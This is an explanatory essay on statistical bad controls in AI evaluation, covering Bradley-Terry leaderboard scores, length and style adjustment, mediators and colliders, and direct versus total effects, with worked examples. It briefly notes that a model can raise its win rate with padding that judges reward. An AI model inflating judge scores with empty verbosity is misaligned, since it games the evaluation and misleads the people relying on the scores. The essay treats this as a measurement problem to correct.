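# Bad controls in AI alignment evaluation: adjusting for length, formatting and refusals

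## How AI answers are scored, and what adjusting a score means

In statistics, a bad control is a variable that an analyst adds to a regression to make an estimate fairer, but that moves the estimate away from the effect the analyst wants to measure. This problem can arise when researchers evaluate AI language models. Judges tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, so researchers often correct scores for length and formatting to avoid rewarding style as if it were quality. But the model itself produces the length and formatting, and some of the extra length may be a worked example that the user needed. The correction can then remove credit for real helpfulness as well as for text or formatting that doesn't help the user. Similarly, an analyst who drops the prompts that a model declined to answer is adjusting for something the model did.

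### Comparing two answers

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as people want, for instance by helping its users or declining dangerous requests. Evaluators rarely have a list of correct answers for scoring helpfulness, so they often compare models instead. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better answer. The evaluator repeats this over many prompts.

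*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known evaluation of this kind, a public website of the same name that is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of grades because a large crowd will not apply one grading standard consistently. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

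Model judges are cheaper than people. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four language models summarize 200 newspaper articles and four judge the summaries; one model did both. Each judge compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, making 2,400 comparisons.

The simplest way to report such results is a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins. Win rates are misleading when models face different opponents. Chiang and colleagues collected more votes on closely matched pairs, where the result was least certain, so a strong model was compared mostly with other strong models and its raw win rate understated its strength.

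### From votes to a score

The Bradley-Terry model deals with unequal opposition by giving every AI model a single number for its strength. If a is the strength of model A and b the strength of model B, then

P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the two models are equally strong, A's probability of winning is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's strength increases relative to the other model's. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the identities of the two models as the predictors. When Arena adopted the method in December 2023, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

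The method assumes that each model's strength stays fixed while the votes come in. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper on Arena's rankings, notes that the votes must also come from an unbiased sample of match-ups, and that some chain of match-ups must connect every model to every other.

Only differences between strengths matter, so a leaderboard can choose its scale freely. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They set the average score at 1000 and stretched the scale so that a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, a convention borrowed from chess ratings. On that scale

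P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In Arena's table for 16 to 22 November 2026, as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reproduced it, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 stood 22nd with 1488. The 39-point gap gives the leader odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, against Kimi K3, which is a predicted win rate of about 56%. The seven-point gap between first and second place predicts a win rate of 51%. An undated list on Arena's site has a wider range, from 1506 points down to 1274, and that difference predicts a win rate of 79%. But scores near the top are so close that a correction of 20 or 30 points can rearrange the table.

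### Adding length to the formula

Before Zarei and colleagues limited the length of the summaries they collected, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. A model that usually writes more therefore starts with an advantage, and an evaluator may want to know how it would score without that advantage.

Adjusting for length, or controlling for it, means estimating the difference between two models as if their answers had been equally long. The crudest way is to keep only the comparisons in which the lengths happened to match. Regression uses all the votes instead. It estimates how much the odds of winning rise with an advantage in length, and attributes that much of each result to length and only the remainder to the model. Length is then a covariate, a measured feature added to the statistical model of the score. In the Bradley-Terry formula it appears as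 one extra term:

P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + γd)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, and γ (gamma) is a single number, estimated from the votes, that measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Because the formula also gives each model its own strength, γ reflects how often a model wins when it writes more or less than it usually does against a given opponent, not just that some models are wordier than others.

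Arena calls this correction style control and applies it to human votes. A benchmark called length-controlled AlpacaEval applies a similar correction to an automated judge's preferences. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang define d in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* as the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. They measure length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (d = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (d = 0.02). Counts of headings, bold text and lists enter the formula in the same way, each with its own coefficient.

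For example, suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always 600 tokens long while B's are 400, so that d is 0.2. In the formula without the length term, a 60% win rate corresponds to a − b = 0.41, or about 70 points on the leaderboard scale. Suppose also that γ, estimated from votes on other pairs of models, is 1. The length term then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.41, which reduces the difference in strength to 0.21, or about 36 points, and the predicted win rate for answers of equal length to 55%.

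That 55% applies to a contest in which both models write the same amount. The same caution applies to any published score that includes style terms, and Arena's *FAQ* indicates that Arena's scores can include them. The gap between two such scores converts into a win rate for answers of equal style, not the share of votes that users gave.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Is the 55% a better description of the two models than the 60%? The regression cannot settle this, because its output is the same whatever the reason for the association between length and winning. The answer depends on what causes what, and statisticians set out such assumptions as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a pairwise evaluation a small diagram is enough:

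- Which **model** answers affects the answer's **substance**, its **length** and its **formatting**.
- The **prompt** affects the same three features, since a proof takes more words than the name of a capital city. It also affects the **verdict** directly, because people judge different subjects differently.
- Substance affects length and formatting. A fuller explanation takes more words, and a procedure with eight steps calls for a numbered list.
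- Substance, length and formatting all affect the verdict.

Substance here means whatever in the answer helps the user, namely correct, relevant and sufficient content and a layout that makes it easier to use. The diagram has no arrow from the prompt to the model because, in an anonymous contest, the site picks the two models regardless of what the visitor typed.

A confounder is a common cause of the thing compared and the outcome, so here it would have to influence both which model answered and which one won. A plausible case arose in December 2023, when Arena separated its votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Arena had retired the March version after OpenAI switched its service to the newer one on 27 June, so the two sets of votes came largely from different months. One hypothesis was that the site's visitors had changed in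 between. The date would then have influenced both which version answered and how people voted. Arena put the old version back online so that the two could compete directly.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, use a series of such diagrams to show which adjustments help. Adjusting for a common cause removes bias. A mediator, however, lies on the path from the thing compared to the outcome, as length does in the chain from model to length to verdict. An analyst who wants the whole effect of using one model instead of another should not adjust for a mediator, because doing so will, in their words, "block the very effect we want to estimate".

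A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and adjusting for it creates a false association between them. Length can also be a collider, because both content and padding add to it. If two models' answers contain equally good content on average but one model pads, comparing only answers of exactly 300 words makes the padder seem to have less to say. Its answers hold perhaps 200 words of content, while the other model's hold 300.

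### Why length is not a confounder

An answer's length is set when a model writes it, so length cannot influence which model answers. It therefore cannot be a common cause of both the choice of model and the verdict, however strongly it predicts winning. The same is true of formatting.

Evaluation papers nevertheless often call length a confounder. Li and colleagues give response length as their example of a confounding variable, though they grant that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), a study of model judges that score companies' climate disclosures, tests whether length is a "confounding factor" by repeating each text to double its length. Most scores fell. This is a sensible test of whether those judges reward length itself, but no result would make length a confounder.

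The term "confounder" is correct for some other questions. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from several model judges and treats verbosity as a confounder because it can push all the judges' scores in the same direction. Verbosity is a common cause when the question is how far the judges agree. If the question is how length itself affects a verdict, then substance is a confounder, because it makes answers both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which both lengthens and improves an answer. If γ in their formula includes some of the benefit of substance, subtracting γd from a model's results also removes some of the credit for its substance.

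Whether researchers treat length as a confounder or a mediator can change a paper's conclusion. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers suppressed an internal feature of Google's Gemma model that they had linked to empathy, and a model judge's rating of one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points. With length and prompt held fixed, the fall was only 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. If length were a confounder, 0.13 would be the corrected figure. But the intervention had changed the length, which the researchers called a potential mediator, so 0.40 is still the intervention's effect on the rating. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), adding length as a covariate to a regression reversed the sign of a training stage's estimated effect. The researchers discarded that result because length was itself a product of the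 training.

### Features fixed before the answer

A prompt's topic differs from length, formatting and refusals because the user settles it before any model responds. If a site pairs models at random, topic does not confound the comparison, though adjusting for it can still make the estimate more precise. If users choose the models, topic can become a confounder, because people may pick one model for programming and another for poetry, and vote differently on the two topics. Adjusting for topic is then the right response. This is a concern at Compar:IA, where Zilinskas and colleagues report that users selected the pair of models themselves in 19% of the decisive votes.

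Position is an even simpler case, because the evaluator decides which answer appears first and the order cannot make an answer any better. Zarei and colleagues showed their judges the same two summaries in both orders and required a choice each time. Depending on the judge and the layout of its instructions, between 24% and 53% of pairs produced contradictory verdicts, in which the judge chose the same position both times and therefore a different summary. All of these contradictions are bias, and an evaluator can remove it by showing every pair in both orders, without losing any information about the answers.

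Length offers no such guarantee, because a longer answer can be a better one. Zarei and colleagues had the models rewrite their summaries to about a tenth of the length of each article. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time, down from 74%, and winning summaries were on average about one word longer than losing ones, down from 13 or 14. Judges could produce this drop by rewarding empty words, or by rewarding facts, if the longer summaries had contained facts from the article that the shorter ones left out. The drop therefore doesn't show how much of the length effect is bias and how much reflects better answers.

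## What adjustment does to a feature the model produces

Statisticians have a long-standing rule against adjusting for features like length that the treatment may have changed. The treatment is whatever a study compares, such as a drug or a college degree. In a model evaluation, the treatment is the choice of model, and the outcome is the judge's verdict.

*Protocol For An Observational Study* (2025), a plan for research on childhood adversity and adult depression, quotes David Cox's 1958 statement of the rule. Cox allowed a covariate if the researcher measured it before assigning the treatments, measured it after assigning them but before they could have an effect, or knows from the nature of the covariate that the treatment does not affect it. A prompt's topic meets the first condition, but answer length meets none of them. *Negative Control Outcome Adjustment in Early-Phase Randomized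 Trials* (2024), a paper on vaccine trials in infants, points out that a covariate the intervention did not affect is acceptable regardless of when it was measured. The device on which a visitor reads the two answers would therefore qualify even if the site recorded it after the vote.

*Causal Inference* (2017), a review of statistical methods, credits the warning about bias to William Cochran in 1957 and to Paul Rosenbaum. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, showed that such an adjustment can remove part or all of the treatment's effect. But Rosenbaum did not ban it outright. In a study without random assignment, leaving the variable out can also bias the result, and adjusting may be advisable in two circumstances:

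- The variable is a plausible stand-in for something relevant that nobody recorded before the treatment. A study of high schools might use test scores from the second year because it lacks scores from before the pupils enrolled.
- The groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment should hardly have changed. Rosenbaum's example is hormone use.

In either case, Rosenbaum wanted the analyst to check how the conclusion shifts under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the variable.

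Neither exception does much to justify adjusting for answer length. In an anonymous contest, both models receive the same prompt, so length can't stand in for an unmeasured difference between prompts. The choice of model is also expected to affect length. The first exception is more relevant when users choose their own model and the operator can't read their prompts, because the length of an answer then provides some information about what the user asked.

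### Occupation and the return to college

Economists usually explain bad controls with an example from a 2008 textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. An analyst wants to know how much a college degree raises earnings. Occupation is a bad control here because a degree changes which occupation a person enters, even though occupation predicts earnings well and graduates and non-graduates do different jobs. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, recount the example and stress that comparing people within an occupation would be hard to interpret even if college were randomly assigned.

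For example, suppose a coin toss decides who goes to college, and a degree changes nobody's pay. The most able quarter of people earn $60,000 a year and everyone else earns $40,000, whatever job they do. All graduates get office jobs, but among non-graduates only the most able quarter do. Graduates and non-graduates both average $45,000, so a simple comparison correctly shows that college has no effect on pay. Among office workers, however, graduates average $45,000 and non-graduates $60,000. An analyst who controls for occupation would conclude that college lowers office workers' pay by $15,000 a year.

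If office jobs also paid more, controlling for occupation would cause a second error by discarding what graduates gain from moving into those jobs. Comparing answers of equal length risks both errors. It discards whatever users gain from fuller answers, and it can match answers to questions that need different amounts of detail, because one model may routinely write 500 words while another does so only when the question requires it.

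Angrist and Pischke advised researchers to "control only for variables that are not themselves caused by" the treatment. Caetano and colleagues agree that including a bad control biases the estimate, but they object to simply dropping it. They study difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an outcome changes over time in a treated group and an untreated one. In that setting, they define a bad control as a variable that the treatment changes and that affects how the outcome would have changed without the treatment. Dropping such a variable amounts to assuming that the comparison never needed it. They propose adjusting instead for the value the variable would have had without the treatment. When they applied this to workers who had lost their jobs, with occupation as the bad control, the estimated loss of earnings was roughly 30% smaller than the estimates from either including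 occupation or leaving it out.

Their objection matters little when a site pairs models at random, because the comparison is then fair without adjusting for length. It matters more when users choose the models. People who want long answers may favour one model, so an evaluator may need to measure how long an answer each prompt called for. One possible measure is the length of a fixed reference model's answer to the same prompt, which reflects the demands of the prompt and doesn't depend on which models are being compared.

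Researchers who doubt a control also often run the regression with and without it to see whether the finding holds. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, examines the large-scale version, in which researchers try every combination of plausible controls and judge a finding by its stability. By this test, the extra pay that American union members earn looks fragile. One regression in five gives a negative estimate, and the ratio of the average estimate to its total uncertainty is 1.05, well below the conventional threshold of 2. But occupation may influence who joins a union, which makes it a confounder, or follow from joining, which makes it a mediator. Okubo drew rival causal diagrams and ran only the regressions that each diagram permits. The union premium was positive and statistically significant in all six diagrams for which a suitable set of controls existed. In a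 seventh, where occupation both precedes and follows union membership, no set of controls worked. The premium had looked fragile because the test pooled regressions that answer different questions.

We cannot tell from the data on union wages which diagram is right, but evaluators of language models know that the choice of model comes before the length of the answer. Scores with and without a length term therefore estimate different quantities, so a model whose rank changes between the two has not failed a robustness check.

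### Which adjustments a causal diagram permits

Under Cinelli and colleagues' definition, whether a variable is a bad control depends on the causal diagram and the effect the analyst wants to estimate. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook that draws heavily on their crash course, works through a series of small diagrams, several of which apply to scoring answers.

The simplest case is a confounder, a variable that biases the estimate when it is left out. In Okubo's reanalysis of a job-training programme, estimates of the effect on annual earnings ran from about −$8,500 to +$1,700, and the changes in sign came from regressions that omitted earnings before enrolment. With those earnings included, the estimates settled near +$1,000. Estimates from an arena whose visitors choose their own models risk the same bias if they ignore topic.

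A precision variable affects the outcome but not the treatment. Adjusting for it can make the estimate less noisy but removes no bias, because the variable causes none. The order of two answers on the screen is an example if the site randomises it. Adjusting for order can still change a Bradley-Terry score. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.5 in strength, and the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is worth 2 on the same scale. A then wins 92% of the votes when it appears first and 18% when it appears second, or 55% overall. A Bradley-Terry model without a term for position would give A a lead of 0.21, while one with the term would recover 0.5. Neither figure is biased. The 0.21 summarises all the votes together, and the 0.5 is A's advantage in any given order. So a change in a score after adjustment is not by itself evidence that the adjustment removed bias.

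The textbook also covers variables that affect a mediator but not the treatment. One example is a user's request for a brief reply, which shortens both answers and is made before either model writes anything. Adjusting for the request partly accounts for length without removing any of the model's effect, and it may improve precision.

*Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias as controlling for a mediator (an intermediate variable on the path from exposure to outcome) or for a proxy that the mediator influences. Length is a mediator if the judge responds to length itself, for instance by taking a long answer as a sign of effort.

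A judge might instead respond only to what an answer contains and never to its length as such. Length would then be a descendant of a mediator, because substance influences both the verdict and the word count. The textbook treats control for such a descendant as partial control for the mediator. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, of regression coefficients, disputes this reading for linear models. For a treatment that has no confounders, Shimokawa's result amounts to

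adjusted coefficient = total effect − effect through the covariate + further bias

If the judge ignores length itself, the middle term is zero and the last term is the whole error. The regression wrongly attributes the benefit of substance to length, then subtracts it from the estimate for any model that writes more. Both accounts imply that the adjusted coefficient misses the total effect, but they disagree about why. Shimokawa's version also gives the size of the error, which makes it useful for the worked example below.

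### Three effects of changing the model

Let A be a baseline model and B its possible replacement. Write Y(B, ℓ) for the score that B's answer to a prompt would get if its length were ℓ, and L(B) for the length B chooses when left alone. E stands for the average over prompts. The total effect of replacing A with B is then

E[Y(B, L(B))] − E[Y(A, L(A))]

Each model writes as it normally does, and every route from model to verdict counts. The controlled direct effect fixes one length for both models:

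E[Y(B, ℓ)] − E[Y(A, ℓ)]

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) finds contrasts of this kind in a paper that Robins published in 1986. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, set beside it a natural direct effect, which lets length vary from prompt to prompt but gives B the lengths that A would have chosen:

E[Y(B, L(A))] − E[Y(A, L(A))]

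The three can differ widely. Suppose A always writes 100 words and B always writes 400, and a judge would score their answers out of ten as follows.

| Model | Score at 100 words | Score at 400 words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 |

The total effect is 8 − 5 = 3. The controlled direct effect is 0 at 100 words and 2 at 400 words, because B uses the extra words better. The natural direct effect is 0, since A always writes 100 words. If A wrote 100 words for half the prompts and 400 for the rest, with the same scores at each length, the natural direct effect would be 1.

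Pearl also defines a natural indirect effect, which here is the change in score from keeping A but giving its answers B's length. It equals 6 − 5 = 1. The direct and indirect effects sum to 1, but the total effect is 3. The other 2 points come from the combination of B's ability with B's length and cannot be assigned to either alone. In a linear model without such combinations, the direct and indirect effects do sum to the total. The usual regression, with one strength per model and one slope for length, assumes that the gap between two models is the same at every length. Here the gap is 0 at one length and 2 at another, but the regression would give a single figure for it, even if the votes included some long answers from A.

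### Which effect to want

Pearl calls the total effect the easiest of these quantities to interpret, define and estimate. A randomised comparison measures it directly, without assumptions about the effect of length. It is also the difference users experience, since someone who switches from A to B receives B's answers at B's length. If those answers are better because they include a worked example, the score should count that improvement. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of model judges that compare answers about images, observes that more informative answers are usually longer.

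*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners phrase requests. Giving a reason for a request makes it longer and often more appropriate. In the tutorial's simulated data, length correlates at 0.38 with human ratings and 0.56 with the models' ratings. Although the correlation is stronger for the models, a correction that reduced it to zero would remove something the human raters valued.

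The total effect has a weakness: it measures how a feature changes the judge's verdict, which may not match how it changes the user's benefit, because judges can reward the wrong thing. In the study of image judges, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and judges scored above 65% accuracy. When the data were resampled so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. An unadjusted score from judges like these would include their preference for informative-looking answers.

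The main argument for comparing models at equal length is that a model can raise its win rate by writing more, even if the content is no better. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this argument and uses a length-controlled evaluation. A score that developers can raise this easily soon stops measuring anything but length. Users and companies can also ask any model for short answers, so its default length may have little to do with how it will perform for them.

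Pearl's example of a birth-control pill adds some support. The pill may cause blood clots directly while also preventing some, because pregnancy encourages clots and the pill prevents pregnancies. Its total effect depends on how many women in a population would otherwise become pregnant, while its direct effect is biologically more stable and carries over from one population to another. Similarly, a model's advantage at 200 words might carry over to a product with a 200-word limit, while its advantage at its usual length would not.

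Pearl's other example, discrimination in hiring, fits less well. A court wants to know whether an employer would have made the same decision about an applicant of another race with everything else the same. Qualifications are a legitimate reason to hire someone, and the court holds them constant to find out whether race, an illegitimate reason, affected the decision. An evaluator does the reverse by holding length constant, because length looks like an illegitimate reason to prefer a response. That makes sense only if length's whole effect on the verdict is illegitimate, but part of that effect comes from explanations that users need.

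"Everything else the same" is also hard to define, because a 500-word proof cannot become a 100-word proof with nothing else changed. An evaluator could ask the model for 100 words, cut the answer off after 100, or have an editor condense it, and each method would produce a different text and probably a different verdict. The formula for the controlled direct effect sets ℓ to a chosen value, so someone has to specify how the length is changed. A regression on ordinary answers leaves this unspecified.

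The natural direct effect suits a narrower purpose. Pearl imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that plans to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Similarly, a company replacing one model with another might ask whether the new one is still an improvement when its answer to each prompt is as long as the old one's. This effect is hard to estimate in medicine because, as Pearl notes, it would require testing the same people with and without the treatment. Evaluators of language models can do something close to that by giving both models the same prompt and asking the new one for an answer as long as the old one's.

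The total effect is the right target for someone choosing a model to use as it comes, provided the judge is sound. Someone with a fixed word limit needs the controlled direct effect at that limit. Most published corrections are instead meant to remove a judge's bias toward padding. Neither effect is defined to do that, and a simple example shows how far adjustment falls short.

### A worked example: substance and padding

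Let every answer consist of substance and padding, measured in the same units, say hundreds of words. The judge gives half as much credit for padding as for substance, although padding does nothing for the user:

length = substance + padding

verdict = 1 × substance + 0.5 × padding

The verdict here is a numerical score, but the same arithmetic would apply to the strengths behind the votes in a Bradley-Terry model. The evaluator sees only the length and the verdict, and regresses the verdict on the model's identity and the length. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), a paper on writing to a required length, uses a regression of this form and describes the adjusted scores as free from length bias.

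Suppose that within each model's answers, substance and padding vary independently, each with variance v. The covariance of length and verdict is then v + 0.5v = 1.5v, and the variance of length is 2v, so the slope for length is 1.5v/2v = 0.75. This is halfway between the judge's credit for substance (1) and its credit for padding (0.5) because each accounts for half of the variation in length.

Two new models, B1 and B2, each write one unit more than the baseline in every answer. B1 adds substance and B2 adds padding, so their true advantages over the baseline, counting only what helps the user, are 1 and 0. The judge's raw scores are 1 and 0.5, which is correct for B1 but too high for B2. Adjusting for length subtracts 0.75 from both scores, leaving B1 at 0.25 and B2 at −0.25.

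The adjustment removes three quarters of B1's real advantage. It also overcorrects B2, subtracting 0.75 for padding that raised its score by only 0.5. This happens because the regression compares each model's typical answer with baseline answers that are one unit longer than usual. Those answers contain, on average, half a unit of extra substance and half a unit of extra padding, which together add 0.75 to the judge's score. B1's extra unit is all substance and adds 1, which leaves B1 0.25 ahead. B2's padding adds only 0.5, so B2 ends up 0.25 behind.

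Shimokawa's formula gives the same result. In this example the judge never responds to length itself, so the true effect of length on the verdict is zero and the entire fitted slope of 0.75 is false credit. The further bias is minus this false credit times the length the model adds, which is 1. This bias of −0.75 changes the total effects on the verdict from 1 and 0.5 to 0.25 and −0.25.

Two more models illustrate how adjustment can affect a ranking. B3 adds 0.4 units of substance and nothing else, while B4 adds one unit of each.

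| Model | Added substance (true advantage) | Added padding | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The raw scores wrongly rank B2, which offers only padding, above B3, and adjustment corrects this. But adjustment also reverses the raw scores' correct ranking of B4 above B3, even though B4 gives the user more than twice as much extra substance as B3.

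One could argue that padding harms users, who have to read it. If each unit of padding reduced a response's value to the user by 0.25, B2's adjusted score of −0.25 would equal its true advantage. B1's adjusted score would still be wrong, because B1 added no padding.

A different slope would not solve the problem either. If all the variation in length within each model came from padding, the slope would be 0.5, and the adjusted scores would be 0.5 for B1 and 0 for B2. B2's score would be correct, but B1 would still lose half its advantage. If all the variation came from substance, the slope would be 1 and the scores would be 0 and −0.5. The correct deduction is 0 for B1 and 0.5 for B2, and no single slope can produce both.

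A gentler correction removes only the excess credit the judge gives to length. The tutorial on learners' requests estimates this excess by regressing the difference between the models' ratings and the human ratings on length. In its simulated data, the excess is 0.23 points on the rating scale for each standard deviation of length. Suppose that human raters in the worked example reward only substance. The difference between the judge's ratings and theirs is then 0.5 × padding, and its slope on length is 0.25. Deducting 0.25 from each model's score leaves B1 with 0.75 and B2 with 0.25. B1's score is closer to the true value than under the full adjustment, but still too low. B2's score is no closer, because it is now 0.25 too high instead of 0.25 too low.

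Publishing both the raw and adjusted scores gives a little more information than either alone. If a model adds both substance and padding, as B4 does, its raw score is too high and its fully adjusted score is too low, so its true advantage is between them. But for other models, the true advantage can fall outside that range. If a model replaced one unit of padding with one unit of substance, its responses would be the same length as the baseline's. Its raw and adjusted scores would both be 0.5, which would make the result look reliable, but its true advantage would be 1.

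The same limitation affects B1 and B2. Their true advantages differ by 1, but their scores differ by only 0.5, both before and after every correction tried here. The two models write the same amount, so any correction based on length deducts the same amount from both. The judge understates the gap because it gives padding half the credit it gives substance, and a response's length doesn't indicate how much of it is padding.

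If the evaluator could measure padding itself, the fitted slope for padding would be 0.5, and adjusting for it would give B1 a score of 1 and B2 a score of 0. Padding, like length, is produced by the model, and it is a mediator between model and verdict. It is still a good control here, because adjusting for it removes exactly the credit that the evaluator wanted to exclude.

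## When the equal-length comparison cannot be estimated

Padding is hard to measure, so most evaluators have to make do with a word count. Some of them still have a good reason to want the controlled direct effect, for instance because their product limits answers to 200 words. To estimate it from the answers that models ordinarily write, an evaluator needs three conditions to hold:

- Nothing unmeasured affects both the length of an answer and the verdict on it.
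- Each model sometimes writes answers of the length in question. Statisticians call this overlap, or positivity.
- The regression has the right functional form, meaning that its formula matches the way verdicts really depend on the model and on length.

Anonymous contests assign models to prompts at random, which might seem to guarantee the first condition. It doesn't.

### Why random assignment is not enough

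SAS's *The CAUSALMED Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, lists four assumptions that Linda Valeri and Tyler VanderWeele set out in 2013 for separating direct from indirect effects. The controlled direct effect needs two of them: there must be no unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the outcome, or of the mediator and the outcome. According to course notes from the University of Washington, randomising the treatment secures the first assumption, but only randomising the mediator secures the second, which the notes describe as often the more dubious. A chatbot contest randomises the treatment (the model) but not the mediator (the length of the response), so it secures only the first.

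If both assumptions hold, the notes give this formula for the controlled direct effect at length ℓ:

E[ E(Y | B, ℓ, W) − E(Y | A, ℓ, W) ]

W is whatever the evaluator has measured about the prompt, such as its topic. The evaluator compares the two models' answers of length ℓ within each topic, then averages the results across topics, weighting each topic by how common it is.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that adjusting for a mediator, the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can bias the estimate. They also showed that even a randomised crossover trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. In a crossover trial every patient takes both treatments in turn, much as both models answer every prompt in a pairwise evaluation. This design shows how A's answer scores at A's length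 and how B's scores at B's length, but not how B's would score at A's length. Pearl notes that an experiment can estimate the controlled direct effect if it randomises both the treatment and the mediator.

The natural direct effect needs all four assumptions. Random assignment satisfies one of the additional two, that the treatment and the mediator have no unmeasured common cause. The other is that the treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. This assumption is implausible for language models, because some models are more thorough than others, and thoroughness affects both length and verdict.

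Measuring thoroughness could still make it possible to estimate the controlled direct effect, but not with an ordinary regression. Leaving thoroughness out distorts the slope for length, while including it removes the credit a model deserves for being thorough. Robins and Greenland instead call for G-computation, which here would average each model's scores at length ℓ over the levels of thoroughness that model actually produces.

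### A padded model that gets blamed for its padding

The trouble does not depend on one model being more thorough than the other. Suppose a judge ignores padding and scores only thoroughness, T, measured in hundreds of words of useful content. Each unit of T adds v points to the score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model's answer to a given prompt is sometimes more thorough and sometimes less. Models A and B are equally thorough on average and equally variable, but B adds p units of padding to every answer:

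A: length = T

B: length = T + p

verdict = v × T for both

The true difference in verdict is zero. It stays zero if an editor adds or cuts padding to make all the answers the same length, because the judge ignores padding.

Among answers of equal length ℓ, A's have T = ℓ and B's have T = ℓ − p, so B's score is lower by p × v. If v and p are both 1, A's 400-word answers contain 400 useful words and score 4, while B's contain 300 and score 3. A regression of the verdict on the model and the length estimates that B is one point worse. It also fits every answer exactly, so the evaluator could not detect the problem from any measure of fit.

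Length is a collider here, so holding it equal matches B's unlucky answers with A's lucky ones. This judge gives no credit for padding, unlike the judge in the earlier example of substance and padding, so adjusting for length can only do harm.

The adjustment does less harm if length also varies for reasons unrelated to thoroughness. If T accounts for a share s of the variation in length within each model, the slope for length is s × v, and the adjustment subtracts p × s × v from B's score. When s is one half, B loses half a point instead of one point. If an experiment set length at random without changing the content, s would be zero and the adjustment would subtract nothing.

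Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, prove the same point for experiments in general. Adjusting for a variable measured after the treatment can bias the result even if that variable has no effect on the outcome. This can happen whenever the treatment affects the variable and something unmeasured affects both the variable and the outcome. Of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 made this mistake by adjusting for a post-treatment variable or using one to select cases.

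They also ran an experiment to show how large the distortion can be. About 1,200 people read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court, and said how likely they would be to vote to keep Eid in office. For a randomly chosen part of the sample, the biography added that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This lowered support by 0.214 on a four-point scale. To test whether the added information lowered support only by making Eid seem more conservative, a researcher might control for how far each participant placed Eid from their own views. The effect then shrinks to −0.057 and is no longer statistically significant.

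Montgomery and colleagues warn against reading −0.057 as the direct effect of the endorsement. The endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.257 among participants who placed Eid close to themselves, and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest. But the endorsement had changed who felt close to Eid. In the close group, people who had read about Trump averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale of conservatism, against 3.7 for people who had not, even though everyone had reported their ideology before the experiment began. Selecting on closeness had undone the balance that random assignment created between the two halves of the sample. Selecting two models' answers for equal length creates the same problem.

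The bias can also go the other way. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics courses, gives the example of a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Patients who received the therapy were also more likely to take antidepressants. People in more difficult circumstances both take antidepressants and have worse symptoms, so a regression that includes antidepressant use makes the drugs look harmful and the therapy's direct effect look larger than its total effect. Similarly, a language model might write more on questions it can't answer correctly. Long answers would then tend to be worse, and adjusting for length would favour the model that pads its answers.

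### What a shared prompt cancels

Pairwise evaluation does control for some unmeasured causes, as sibling studies do. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* explains that comparing siblings within a family controls for everything they share, such as their parents' education, whether or not anyone measured it. In pairwise evaluation, the two answers share a prompt. If a request for a proof adds 300 words to both answers and lowers both scores by one point, the differences in length and score don't change. A judge's general severity cancels out for the same reason.

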